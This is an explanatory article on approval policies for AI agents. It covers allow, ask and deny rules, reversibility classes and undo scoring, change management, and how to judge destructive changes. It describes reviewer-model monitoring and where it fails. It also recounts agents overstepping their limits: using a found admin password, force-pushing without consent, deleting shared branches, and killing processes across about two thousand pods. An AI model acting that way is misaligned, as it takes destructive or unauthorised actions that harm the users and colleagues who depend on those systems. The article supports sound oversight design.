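# Which AI agent actions should need approval: defining high-risk and irreversible changes

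## What does an approval policy decide, and what makes an action high-risk?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. An agent with a shell (where programmers type commands), a database client or a cloud account can change a database, not just answer questions about it as a chatbot can. An *action* is one tool call with its arguments, judged by its effect on the world.

An *approval policy* is a set of written rules that determine which actions an AI agent may take freely, which need approval and which are prohibited. Most actions are routine, such as reading a file, searching a folder or running a test. A few could delete customers' records, give a stranger access to a server or take a website offline, and the agent can carry those out just as quickly.

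### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a developer types "tidy up the test database" into a coding agent. The model behind the agent can only produce text, so it cannot change the database directly. Instead, it writes a *tool call*, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the shell and the command to run in it. A separate program runs or blocks the call and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. A small job may take dozens of these rounds.

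The first call here is probably a query that lists the tables and their sizes. It changes nothing, so a sensible policy lets it run. The list includes forty tables whose names begin with "tmp", and the second call is a command to drop them, which deletes the tables and everything in them. Perhaps the developer wanted that, but "tidy up" could also mean removing duplicate rows, or deleting everything and reloading the sample data, and the five-word request doesn't specify which. A policy can hold this call until a person reviews it. Suppose the drop then fails because another program is using the tables, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file. Its third call would use that password to shut the other program down. Nobody gave the agent the password, and a policy can forbid the call outright.

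The three basic outcomes of an approval policy are allow, ask and forbid. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implements them as allow, ask and deny rules. According to its documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies every command that starts with "aws" (the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud), a narrower rule that allows one harmless listing command has no effect. The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model outputs, whereas an instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete tables", influences what the model attempts but doesn't stop a call that it makes anyway.

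"Ask" produces an *approval prompt*. In Claude Code, the person sees the command and a short description of it, and can accept once, accept and stop future prompts about similar commands, or refuse. If the person refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working, quite possibly towards the same goal by another route. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer a mode in which a separate AI model, called a *reviewer model*, acts in place of the person and allows or blocks the action.

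An approval policy usually works alongside a *sandbox*, a technical boundary around the agent. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, for the company's coding agent Codex, the sandbox determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy determines when it must ask for permission, for instance before it does something outside the sandbox. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same distinction. The two are easy to confuse because a strict sandbox makes many approval requests unnecessary. For example, an agent with no network route to the live database doesn't need a rule about deleting it.

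Organisations can also prevent an agent's users from changing part of the policy. At the University of Vermont, users cannot override what the centrally managed settings for Claude Code deny. OpenAI's administrators have similar requirements for Codex.

An approval policy needs criteria for sorting actions, because requiring approval for every action or for none works badly. An agent that stops at each of its dozens of calls saves its user little work, and a person who has approved thirty harmless file reads is unlikely to study the next request carefully (a later section covers the evidence on how far approval habits weaken the check). If the agent never asks, the outcome depends on how the model interprets a phrase like "tidy up", and one wrong reading is enough to lose the data before anybody notices. AWS's design guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval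 workflows* also lists uniform oversight as a mistake, because it gives some actions too much oversight and others too little.

### Four properties of an action

People who call an action "risky" may mean any of several things. Four of them matter for an approval policy.

*Severity* is how much harm the action would do, if wrong, before someone corrected it. *Reversibility* is how fully the action can be put right. An action is restorable if someone with the authority can put the earlier state back exactly, compensable if someone can only make up for the harm, as a refund does for a charge, and irreversible otherwise. *Blast radius* is all the systems, data and people the action can affect if it goes wrong. *Authorisation* is what the user or the organisation has actually permitted, which may exclude actions that would serve their goal, such as using the administrator's password to tidy the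 database.

These properties often occur together. Dropping a business's main database, for example, rates badly on the first three. But any two of them can also occur separately, so a policy that tracks only one will misclassify some actions. A mistake can be severe even if it is reversible. If an agent sends a large payment to the wrong supplier, the company can recover the money, but if the refund takes a week and salaries are due tomorrow, the mistake is still severe. An action can also be irreversible without being severe. Deleting an empty scratch file that has no backup is strictly irreversible, because the original and its timestamps can't be recovered, but the loss does no harm.

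| Properties | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Severity and blast radius | Overwriting the allergy entry in one patient's record affects a single person, and could kill them. |
| Severity and authorisation | A manager orders an hour's shutdown of the payment system for maintenance. The agent has full permission, and customers still cannot pay. |
| Reversibility and blast radius | A settings switch hides a button from every user of an app. Flipping it back restores the button for all of them. |
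| Reversibility and authorisation | An agent renames a colleague's folder that nobody asked it to touch. A second rename undoes the first, which still had no permission behind it. |
| Blast radius and authorisation | An agent changes one line in a settings file that belongs to another team. The line affects one minor report, and the agent had no business there. |

Someone who knows the systems can estimate severity, reversibility and blast radius by looking at the command and what it acts on. Authorisation depends instead on what people have said, so the same command can be permitted on Monday and not on Tuesday. OpenAI appears to keep authorisation separate from risk for this reason. The reviewer model in Codex can approve a low-risk action by itself, and a high-risk one if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The authorised action is still just as risky, but taking it is the user's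 decision.

AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility instead. Low-risk, reversible actions go in its *autonomous* tier. Medium-risk actions go in a *notify* tier, where the agent proceeds and an operator knows about it, which is a useful option between allow and ask. Actions that are "high-risk or irreversible" need explicit approval. AWS has no forbidden tier, but it recommends an automatic filter that removes policy violations before a person sees them.

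The "or" in that last tier seems too broad. Read literally, it would require human review for deleting the empty scratch file and every other temporary file an agent creates in a day's work. Irreversibility should presumably count only when the possible harm passes some minimum. Reversibility shouldn't excuse a severe action whose harm arrives before the remedy does, as with the payment. A workable definition would be that an action is high-risk when getting it wrong could do serious harm, to one person or many, that nobody could put right in time. Authorisation is the separate question of whether this agent may take this action now.

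Under this definition, it is hard to tell from the command alone whether dropping the forty temporary tables is high-risk. It is low-risk if one developer uses the test database and a script rebuilds it every night, but not if thirty developers share it and one of them has three weeks of results saved only in a table called "tmp_final".

None of this accounts for likelihood, although ordinary risk assessment weighs how bad an outcome would be by how probable it is. Leaving it out is defensible at the start, because an engineer can work out what dropping a table does but can hardly predict how often an agent will misread a request. After some months of records the organisation may know better, and IT departments have long had a way of using such records.

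### What approval policies inherit from change management

Long before AI agents, companies developed *change management* to keep their own staff from accidentally breaking live systems when making changes. A common reference for it is ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. ITIL's current definition of a change, quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, covers any addition, alteration or removal that could affect a service, even indirectly. Much of what an agent does to a live system beyond reading would count.

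ITIL describes three types of change (standard, normal and emergency), according to *Change types* by ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments use to track changes. Stanford University IT's *Change Types* gives a working version of the scheme with thresholds.

A *normal change* is the default. The requester submits it early enough to allow for testing. At Stanford, it then needs technical approval, business approval and the consent of a change advisory board, a standing committee that reviews proposed changes. If the request misses the usual lead time, the system relabels it "expedited", but it still goes through the same approvals.

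A *standard change* is one that the board has approved in advance. At Stanford, the change must be low-risk and repeatable without deviation, and it must have already gone through the normal process three to five times without trouble. The board then approves a template. Staff can fill in a few blanks, such as a version number or server name, and make the change without asking again.

*Emergency changes* restore a service that is down or prevent imminent damage, such as data corruption. Staff act first, and the formal record, review and approval come later.

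The first two types carry over to agents, with a standard change corresponding to "allow" and a normal change to "ask". The way a change becomes pre-approved carries over less well. Claude Code's approval prompt can offer to run a command and not ask again, and for shell commands that choice saves a rule for future sessions in the same code repository. One keystroke therefore replaces Stanford's three to five clean runs and committee review. That seems reasonable for running a test suite, which is Anthropic's own example. But the saved rule ends in a wildcard, so it allows any text after "npm test", whereas a Stanford template lets people fill in only the blanks that the board has seen.

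A policy that sorts agent actions into allow, ask and forbid has no safe equivalent of an emergency change. The emergency category works because an accountable person declares the emergency and answers for it the next day. An agent that could declare its own emergencies could bypass the whole policy when something has already gone wrong and its information about the system is probably least accurate. An organisation that wants agents to help during outages would do better to have a named person declare the emergency and widen the agent's permissions until it ends.

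Practice has been moving away from central committees, which are slow. Metro State University's *Change Enablement* makes the level of assessment proportional to the risk. It also notes that ITIL's fourth edition encourages organisations to spread authority to peer reviewers or automated tests. Using a reviewer model arguably continues this trend. But a change board considers a planned piece of work with a stated purpose, whereas an approval policy is applied to one command at a time, and the purpose of the whole task may not be visible in any single command.

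### "High-risk" in the EU AI Act means something else

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses the term "high-risk", but it classifies AI systems by the use their provider intends, not single actions. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the four levels in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview (unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk) resemble a longer version of forbid, ask and allow.

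Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The first is that the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover and that must undergo an outside safety assessment. The second is that the system has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

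Software that sorts job applications falls under the second route, even though it only reads CVs and records scores. An agent that maintains an online bookshop's code would ordinarily fall outside the eight areas, even if it has a password that would let it erase every order the shop has taken. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives two examples close to IT operations. An AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk because it has a direct safety function, but one that manages trouble tickets for critical digital infrastructure is not.

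Approval prompts don't move a system from one class to the other. For the second route, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the intended purpose as the only thing that decides whether a listed use applies, and a provider cannot escape the high-risk class just by adding a human to the process. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. A human role can help a provider only indirectly, as evidence that the system qualifies for an exemption because it does a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a note for employers, likewise concludes that a hiring tool may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

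The guidelines are a draft and aren't binding. After a 2026 amendment, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

Under the draft, the European Commission assesses agents as a whole when they work together through linked actions towards a high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking parts. If a provider presents its system as suitable for practically anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A customer can also change the classification. A company that uses a general office agent, not previously classed as high-risk, to rank job applicants may take on the legal obligations of a provider, however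 carefully its approval policy treats each command.

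## When can an AI agent's action be undone?

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of contracts from a company's shared drive. Whether anyone can undo this depends on whether the drive keeps deleted files and for how long, whether the agent or only an administrator can restore them, and what people have done in the meantime because the contracts were missing. You can't tell these things from the delete command alone, so calling an action reversible means predicting that someone will be able to restore a particular state before it's too late.

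An approval policy has to predict, before an action runs, whether it can be undone. Researchers proposed at least three schemes for this in 2026, and they differ on how to classify even some ordinary actions, such as sending an email.

### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions that must all hold before anyone can restore a state exactly. The earlier state must exist in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

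An agent that raises an online shop's discount from 5% to 50% may be unable to fully undo the change, even if the shop's log records the old figure. If the agent has permission only to raise discounts, a manager has to restore the 5%. And if forty customers have already ordered at half price, restoring the discount doesn't change their orders.

The condition about the actor is stricter than ordinary usage. If an administrator restores a deleted table from a complete backup, most people would say that the deletion was reversible. Waghmare and Sufi would not class it as restorable for the agent, because the agent could not restore the table itself. The stricter condition makes sense for deciding what an agent may do unattended, since an administrator may not be available when the action needs to be undone.

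The condition about outsiders poses a different problem, because the policy classifies an action before it runs, when nobody knows who will see the result. A restorable action can stop being restorable minutes later, once an outsider has seen it.

### The five classes, R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The table gives their definition of each class and the policy they suggest for it, along with examples that are not theirs. The "principal" is the actor whose authority and recovery tools are in question, here the agent.

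| Class | Suggested policy | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The agent acts alone. | "No external state change within the declared effect boundary." | Reading a row from a database |
| R1, restorable | The agent acts, then tells someone. | "Prior state is recorded, writable by the principal and unobserved outside its control." | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
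| R2, compensable | The agent asks, or spends from a budget that someone approved earlier. | "A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost." | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | The agent asks every time. | "Recovery requires a human, outside process or unbounded effort." Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belong here. | Removing a colleague's login |
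| R4, irreversible | The agent never acts alone. | "Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction or another consequence that cannot be recalled or compensated." | Emailing a customer list to an outsider |

The R4 label means only that the agent may not take the action on its own initiative. A person can still authorise it.

The scheme classifies each call as if it will succeed and do what the agent requested, so it doesn't cover a faulty tool that deletes the wrong table. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. For example, editing a private file and emailing it to a supplier in one call is an R4 action, even if someone could easily restore the file.

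R3, the least tidy of the five classes, covers both actions that need a human to reverse them and whole categories of action, such as access changes, regardless of how easy they are to reverse. If an agent gives a colleague access to an empty folder and can remove that access a minute later, the action is still R3. The paper acknowledges that the class combines two ideas. The category rule is presumably there because access changes can do harm while they last, which is a matter of severity rather than reversibility.

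### Saving the earlier state first

Many destructive actions become restorable if someone saves the current state first. Waghmare and Sufi call this *capture*. They require the organisation to declare what the copy contains, how to restore from it and how long it will last. The system must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs, and the action's audit record must point to the copy. If the copy fails, the action goes back to its original class, which usually means the agent has to ask for approval.

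A backup copy lowers an action's class only for the effects it covers. Backing up a private file does not help undo a payment, an access change or a message triggered by the same call.

Some coding agents already do a version of this. According to openoxide's *Undo and Redo*, a third party's reading of several agents' source code, Codex stores a hidden snapshot of the whole working folder before each turn, including files that the project doesn't track. That snapshot can't restore a remote database that the agent changed in the same turn. Aider, another coding assistant, refuses to undo a change once the user has pushed it to a shared server. Other people may have the change by then, so this rule resembles the condition that nobody outside has seen it.

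The software that Waghmare and Sufi released checks only the declaration and the confirmation. The organisation still has to make the copy and know that it is complete. It also has to restore from the copy without doing further damage, which is harder than it sounds.

### Restoring the old state can destroy newer work

Suppose a system saves a copy of a staff handbook at 9:00, and an agent then rewrites the holiday paragraph with the wrong number of days. At 9:20 a colleague corrects the expenses paragraph. At 9:40 someone notices the holiday mistake and restores the 9:00 copy, which removes the mistake but also erases the colleague's correction. Checking the undo by comparing the file with the 9:00 copy would not reveal this loss, because the two would match exactly.

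This problem is older than AI agents. *Reflections on Undo*, a theoretical paper on undo in software, describes it in multi-user programs, where other people may have changed a shared object before someone decides to undo a mistake in it.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit in this situation. The first restores the whole snapshot regardless of later changes. The second restores it only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise leaves it for a person to resolve. The third, a *three-way merge*, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. In the handbook, the holiday paragraph still matches the agent's version, so the merge restores the original. The expenses paragraph no longer matches the agent's version because somebody has changed it since, so the merge leaves it alone.

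They used four small test files, which differed in character set and line endings, and ran each of them through four scenarios with each method. That makes 48 observations. The four files behaved identically throughout:

| Scenario | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file afterwards | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
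| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Both edits stay | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left for a person | File left for a person |
| The system could not save a copy | Edit withheld | Edit withheld | Edit withheld |

Waghmare and Sufi then tried six real tools for Git and SQLite, in 16 scenarios with two test cases each, and got the same results when they repeated the whole set. Git is the program most developers use to track versions of code, and a *commit* records a set of changes. A command called a soft reset undid an ordinary commit completely in both test cases. When the commit finished merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. When another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the reset stepped back by one commit,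 as designed, which removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

In SQLite, a small database engine, an agent can remove a table it created by dropping it, but this doesn't always restore the database exactly. If the table uses AUTOINCREMENT to number its rows, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, which remains, empty, after the drop. Most people would accept the leftover, so creating such a table is compensable but not strictly restorable. Dropping the table also destroys any row a colleague has added in the meantime, even if the database then looks exactly as it did at the start.

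A conditional undo worked better for changes to existing data. If an agent changes a price from 10 to 12, the conditional undo sets it back to 10 only if it is still 12. In the tests, this restored the old value even when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the undo left the later value in place.

The same paper also tested whether unsent drafts could be recovered after a browser tab was closed, with 46 cases in Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome), 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, each run twice. Reopening the tab recovered the text of an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three. If the page had saved every change on the computer as the user typed, the full draft returned in all three. The test methods differed between browsers, so the browsers themselves may not explain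 the different results. Still, no single label for "close the tab" would have been right in every case.

These were small tests on invented files, chosen to test particular claims. They can disprove a blanket statement, as when one lost merge record shows that a soft reset doesn't always undo a commit, but they can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in practice. In every test, a colleague finished editing before the undo began, and none of the tests covered crashes, expired copies or permissions that changed in between. The class labels for 536 existing tools are also drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a selection of 150 tools, with help from AI suggestions. They have no data from a live deployment and don't claim that the scheme has reduced harm in production.

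### Compensation, from databases to agents

Database designers faced the colleague problem in the 1980s. A database normally groups related changes into a *transaction* and hides them from everyone else until the transaction finishes. If the transaction fails, the database can erase its changes as if they had never happened. This works for changes that take milliseconds, but everyone else would have to wait for a job that takes hours.

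In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* gives the example of booking a trip. If the system can't book the hotel, it cancels the car and the flight.

Cancelling the flight must remove that one reservation without undoing any made after it. Suppose the airline has 50 reservations, the trip adds one, and two strangers then book as well, which makes 53. Restoring the old count of 50 would wipe out the strangers' reservations. The compensating transaction must instead subtract one, leaving 52 reservations, a set the database has never held before.

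*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) sets out what such a step can guarantee. In the paper's terms, a transaction is *externalized* once another transaction has read its results. After that, compensation tries to cancel the original transaction without disturbing what others have built on it, and the result may differ from the state that would have existed if the original had never run. In the paper's example, a customer returns goods, but the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop must decide whether to give cash or store credit, whether to cancel the supplier's order and whether to keep the customer on the list. Because restoring an "accepted" state, as R2 is defined, can require such decisions, the policy should specify who accepts the result.

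*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies these ideas to agents and credits the saga as a model. It studies what an agent should do when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task, and it classes actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. The paper uses "idempotent" for actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file, so this class corresponds to R0. The name is confusing because "idempotent" usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting a file is idempotent in that usual sense, even though the first deletion destroys the file.

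They also define a *reversibility ratio* for a task:

ρ(T) = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (all available tools)

An AI travel agent might have eight tools: two that search for information, two that edit private drafts, two that make bookings that someone can cancel for a fee, and two that make final payments. The search and draft tools give it a ratio of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If the company adds four more search tools, the ratio rises to 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67, but the agent can still make the same payments. The ratio is a rough guide to how easily plans can change during a task, but it would be a poor reason to relax approvals.

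It also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are irreversible or cost something to reverse. That would follow only if the agent used its tools about equally often. In their event-planning task, at most 7 of the 15 planned steps are such actions, because the first 8 are not. But at a ratio of 0.25, the formula gives at least 11.

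The paper's central claim is that an agent's flexibility is limited by how reversible its actions are, because planning, however clever, cannot remove the consequences of an action it has already taken. The paper proves this, but the proof follows directly from how it defines the classes. The useful part is the advice to put compensable and irreversible steps as late in a task as possible and to give tools a way to compensate.

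The paper tests a method that finds the earliest action in conflict with the new instructions, undoes or compensates everything from that point, and plans the rest again. In the main experiment, with 1,008 DeepSeek-V3 runs across all methods, an AI judge gave this method an average score of 3.07 out of 5. Compensating everything and starting over scored 3.17, but it discarded 11.41 completed steps per run, compared with 0.78 for the new method. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the new method scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the user's change (2.08). All the tools were simulated and came with reversibility labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether an organisation can assign those labels correctly.

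### Scoring an undo from 0 to 1

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a number. Before an agent's call runs, their software searches for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse it and scores that sequence. The search relies on a list that a human curator has written by hand. Each entry describes how a tool's effect can be reversed, if at all, and carries a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the curator's confidence. Each step of the undo gets a score, φ, from the type of its entry:

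| Type | What the curator's entry declares | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses this one exactly | w |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for this one, with a loss such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system, as an email does | 0 |

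The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

In the version that the authors tested, the software blocks the call if no complete sequence exists or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent adds a bag to a booking and moves the customer to a later flight. Adding the bag is a T2 action with a weight of 0.99, and its condition holds, so it scores 0.99. The flight change is T3, because changing back costs a fare difference. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The pair scores min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855 and goes ahead. If the agent also emails the customer a voucher, that step scores 0, so the whole sequence does too.

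Because the score takes the minimum, ten flight changes, each with its own fare difference, score the same 0.855 as one. Kang and colleagues add up the losses, but they use the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed. The score also combines the curator's confidence with the size of the loss. An exact undo that the curator is 75% sure about scores 0.75 and fails, while an undo that the curator is certain about but that loses a fifth of the value scores 0.80 and passes.

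Kang and colleagues ran POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They tried six models in each business, with 150 attempted runs per combination, and compared the average task score with and without POLAR. The score was higher with POLAR in 8 of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four of the weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models got worse. At the shop, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with POLAR.

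POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, according to the log of blocked calls. Customers often want these, which may explain the losses at the shop. A return may be impossible to take back, but the customer has asked for it. A reversibility score contains no information about authorisation, so it can't distinguish a requested return from one the agent started by mistake.

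Another result casts doubt on the scoring. In one variant, the authors kept only the T1 entries. The airline has none, so the software blocked nearly every change the agent attempted. The average task score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in separate runs. Perhaps weaker models do better at the airline because something stops them from changing bookings. The authors concede that they haven't shown an advantage over a crude blocker, and that a task score doesn't measure prevented harm. The software also never carries out the undo sequences it finds, so nobody knows how many of them would work.

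### Disclosure and deadlines

If an agent posts a customer's home address on a public forum and deletes the post two minutes later, the forum looks as it did before, but anyone who read the post still knows the address and may have copied it. Restoring the forum from a backup doesn't change that. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Organisations that use the scheme can lower other classes if they document the reason, but they can't lower this one. POLAR likewise assigns a score of 0 to an action that sends an email.

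Zhai and colleagues instead list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. A correction is good enough if the email gave the wrong venue for a dinner, but useless if it contained someone's medical records. Readers can't unlearn either message, though, so it seems clearer to call both irreversible and distinguish them by severity. The wrong venue does so little harm that a policy could reasonably let an agent send such messages without approval.

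Actions that trigger automatic notifications are harder to classify. Editing a ticket in a project tracker may send an email to everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi classify the edit by whether the agent can restore the ticket, and don't count the emails as a disclosure. They note that a reviewer who counted every notification might choose a higher class. That would be reasonable where customers can follow tickets, since they would receive the emails too.

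Some actions are reversible only for a while. *The Write Side of the Agent* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on agent design, gives the example of a bulk email, which the sender may be able to recall for seconds or minutes but not after delivery. Some mail programs hold each message for a few seconds so that an "undo send" button can cancel it before it goes out. Organisations can do the same with agents by delaying a deletion or a payment.

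Other windows close because a system deletes old backups to save space, or because people start to rely on the changed data. The length of the window matters less than whether somebody notices the mistake before it closes. Thirty days of backups are plenty if staff notice a broken website within minutes, but they don't help if the agent deletes invoices at the start of a quarter and nobody looks for them until the end.

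### Actions that nobody has classified

Every scheme needs a rule for calls that aren't on its list. Waghmare and Sufi assign them R4. Kang and colleagues block any change that the software can't find a way to undo completely. The argument for this caution is that wrongly treating an action as irreversible only adds an unnecessary approval prompt, while wrongly treating it as harmless may lose data permanently. A policy can make an exception for an empty scratch file, but not for an unknown action, because the harm it could do is also unknown.

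This caution leads to many approval prompts when unknown actions are common. Of the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked, 910 had no complete undo in the curator's list, and there is no record of how many of those would have done any harm. Under the R4 default, a company that connects a new tool with fifty functions may at first get prompts for all fifty, including the ones that only read data. Somebody should classify the functions before the staff get used to approving everything. An AI model can write the first draft, as in POLAR's design, where a draft entry doesn't affect the score until the curator accepts it.

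## Which destructive changes should wait for approval?

A *destructive change* removes or replaces something that already existed, or stops something that was running. Deleting a file is the obvious example, but an agent can also destroy data with commands that don't contain a word like "delete".

| Form | Example | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing a customer's record | The record |
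| Overwriting | Saving a new price list under the old file's name | The old prices |
| Truncation | Emptying a table but keeping the table itself | Every row |
| Rewriting history | Replacing a branch on a shared code server with the agent's own version (a "force push") | Any commits that the agent's version lacks |
| Stopping work in progress | Ending a calculation that has run for two days | Any results the program hasn't saved |

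Restoring a backup should also wait for approval, since it can erase newer work. Replit is a service where people build and host apps with an AI agent. Its *Data recovery* warns that someone who has restored the live database to an earlier moment can go back further but can't go forward again. If an agent restores Monday's data when the user wanted Tuesday's, Tuesday's orders are gone unless a separate backup has them.

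Most destructive changes are routine, so a policy has to pick out the few that could do serious harm.

### Five tests

Severity, reversibility, blast radius and authorisation are hard to judge in the abstract. For a destructive change, though, they come down to five questions that somebody can usually answer by checking a fact:

1. Does a copy survive beyond the reach of the same credentials? (reversibility)
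2. Who owns the target? (authorisation)
3. Did the user name the target, or did the agent infer it? (authorisation)
4. How many objects does the action affect? (blast radius)
5. Is the target part of *production*, the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on? (severity)

Credentials, such as a password or an access token, prove to a system that the agent may act. The first test includes them because a copy is little use if the same mistake can destroy it. If a folder of invoices is backed up in one of its own subfolders, an agent that deletes the folder deletes the backup too. A copy on another disk survives that command, but the agent can still erase it if the same login works on that disk. The safest place for a copy is an account for which the agent has no credentials.

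Agents often get ownership wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes some dangerous actions to honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test one or somebody else's Git branch (a separate line of work) for the agent's own. A name like "tmp" is weak evidence that the agent owns a file. A record that the agent created the file ten minutes ago is much better evidence, provided nobody else has written to it since.

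The third test checks whether the user's words cover the exact target and operation. "Delete report_old.csv" passes for that file, but "free up some space" fails because it names no file. The test is harder to apply than it looks. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer model had let through, it found that the model had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, an operation the user hadn't mentioned.

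Counting the objects a command would affect catches mistakes in patterns and filters, which can turn one command into thousands of deletions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs that a computing cluster runs as a unit). Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer model flagged the commands before they ran. The count has to include the target's contents, since deleting one folder or database can destroy more than deleting a thousand files.

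Whether a system is in production matters because other people depend on production systems. Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions on a harm scale from 0 to 10, and its examples put overwriting a scratch file at 0 and deleting rows from a production database at 7. But production systems aren't always labeled, and the label may be wrong.

### Combining the answers

Requiring approval whenever an action fails any test would catch every scratch file that has no backup. The following rule is more workable.

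Any destructive change to production should wait for approval, even with a good backup, because customers may lose service while someone restores it. Outside production, the agent can go ahead if it made the target in the current session. It can also go ahead if the user owns the target and either named it or has a tested copy out of the agent's reach. Any other destructive change should wait, and so should any that affects more than, say, twenty objects the agent didn't make. If nobody knows whether a condition is met, the agent should treat it as unmet.

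If the target belongs to a colleague, the approval prompt should go to that colleague, because the user running the agent may know no more about the target than the agent does.

Some destructive changes belong in the forbidden category, above all deleting backups. A developer asked to approve the deletion in the middle of another task can't easily judge whether the company will need last month's copy, and an administrator who wants to remove it can do so without an agent.

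### "Clean up old branches" and "cancel my job"

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents where its agents went wrong and uses adapted examples from it to show what its reviewer model should block. Two of these examples begin with short, ordinary requests.

In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. Anthropic blocks this because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

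A colleague who has a copy of a deleted branch can restore it, so "irreversible" may be too strong. But the agent didn't know whether anyone had a copy, so the deletion still fails the first test. It also fails the second and third, because colleagues may own the branches and the agent chose them by a pattern. A good approval prompt would list every branch with its last author and date, and mark those whose work exists nowhere else. The user could then approve deleting twelve and keep three. If the prompt showed only the pattern, the user would have to guess which branches it matched.

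In the other case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic would block this because the user may have meant a different job, and the chosen job could belong to someone else.

Only one job was at stake here, so a policy that required approval only for mass deletions would have missed it. The ownership test is easy to apply if the cluster records who started each job. If the user has exactly one job running, "my job" identifies it well enough and the agent can cancel it. If the user has three, the agent should ask which one. A wrong guess loses at most an hour of work if the job saves its progress every hour, but all of it if the job saves only at the end.

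### `git reset --hard` with and without uncommitted work

A developer's files often contain edits that aren't in any Git commit yet. The command `git reset --hard` makes the files that Git tracks match a commit, by default the latest one. An agent can use it to quickly abandon a failed attempt and start again.

If the working folder, or *working tree*, is clean, meaning it has no uncommitted edits, the command changes nothing and an agent can run it without approval.

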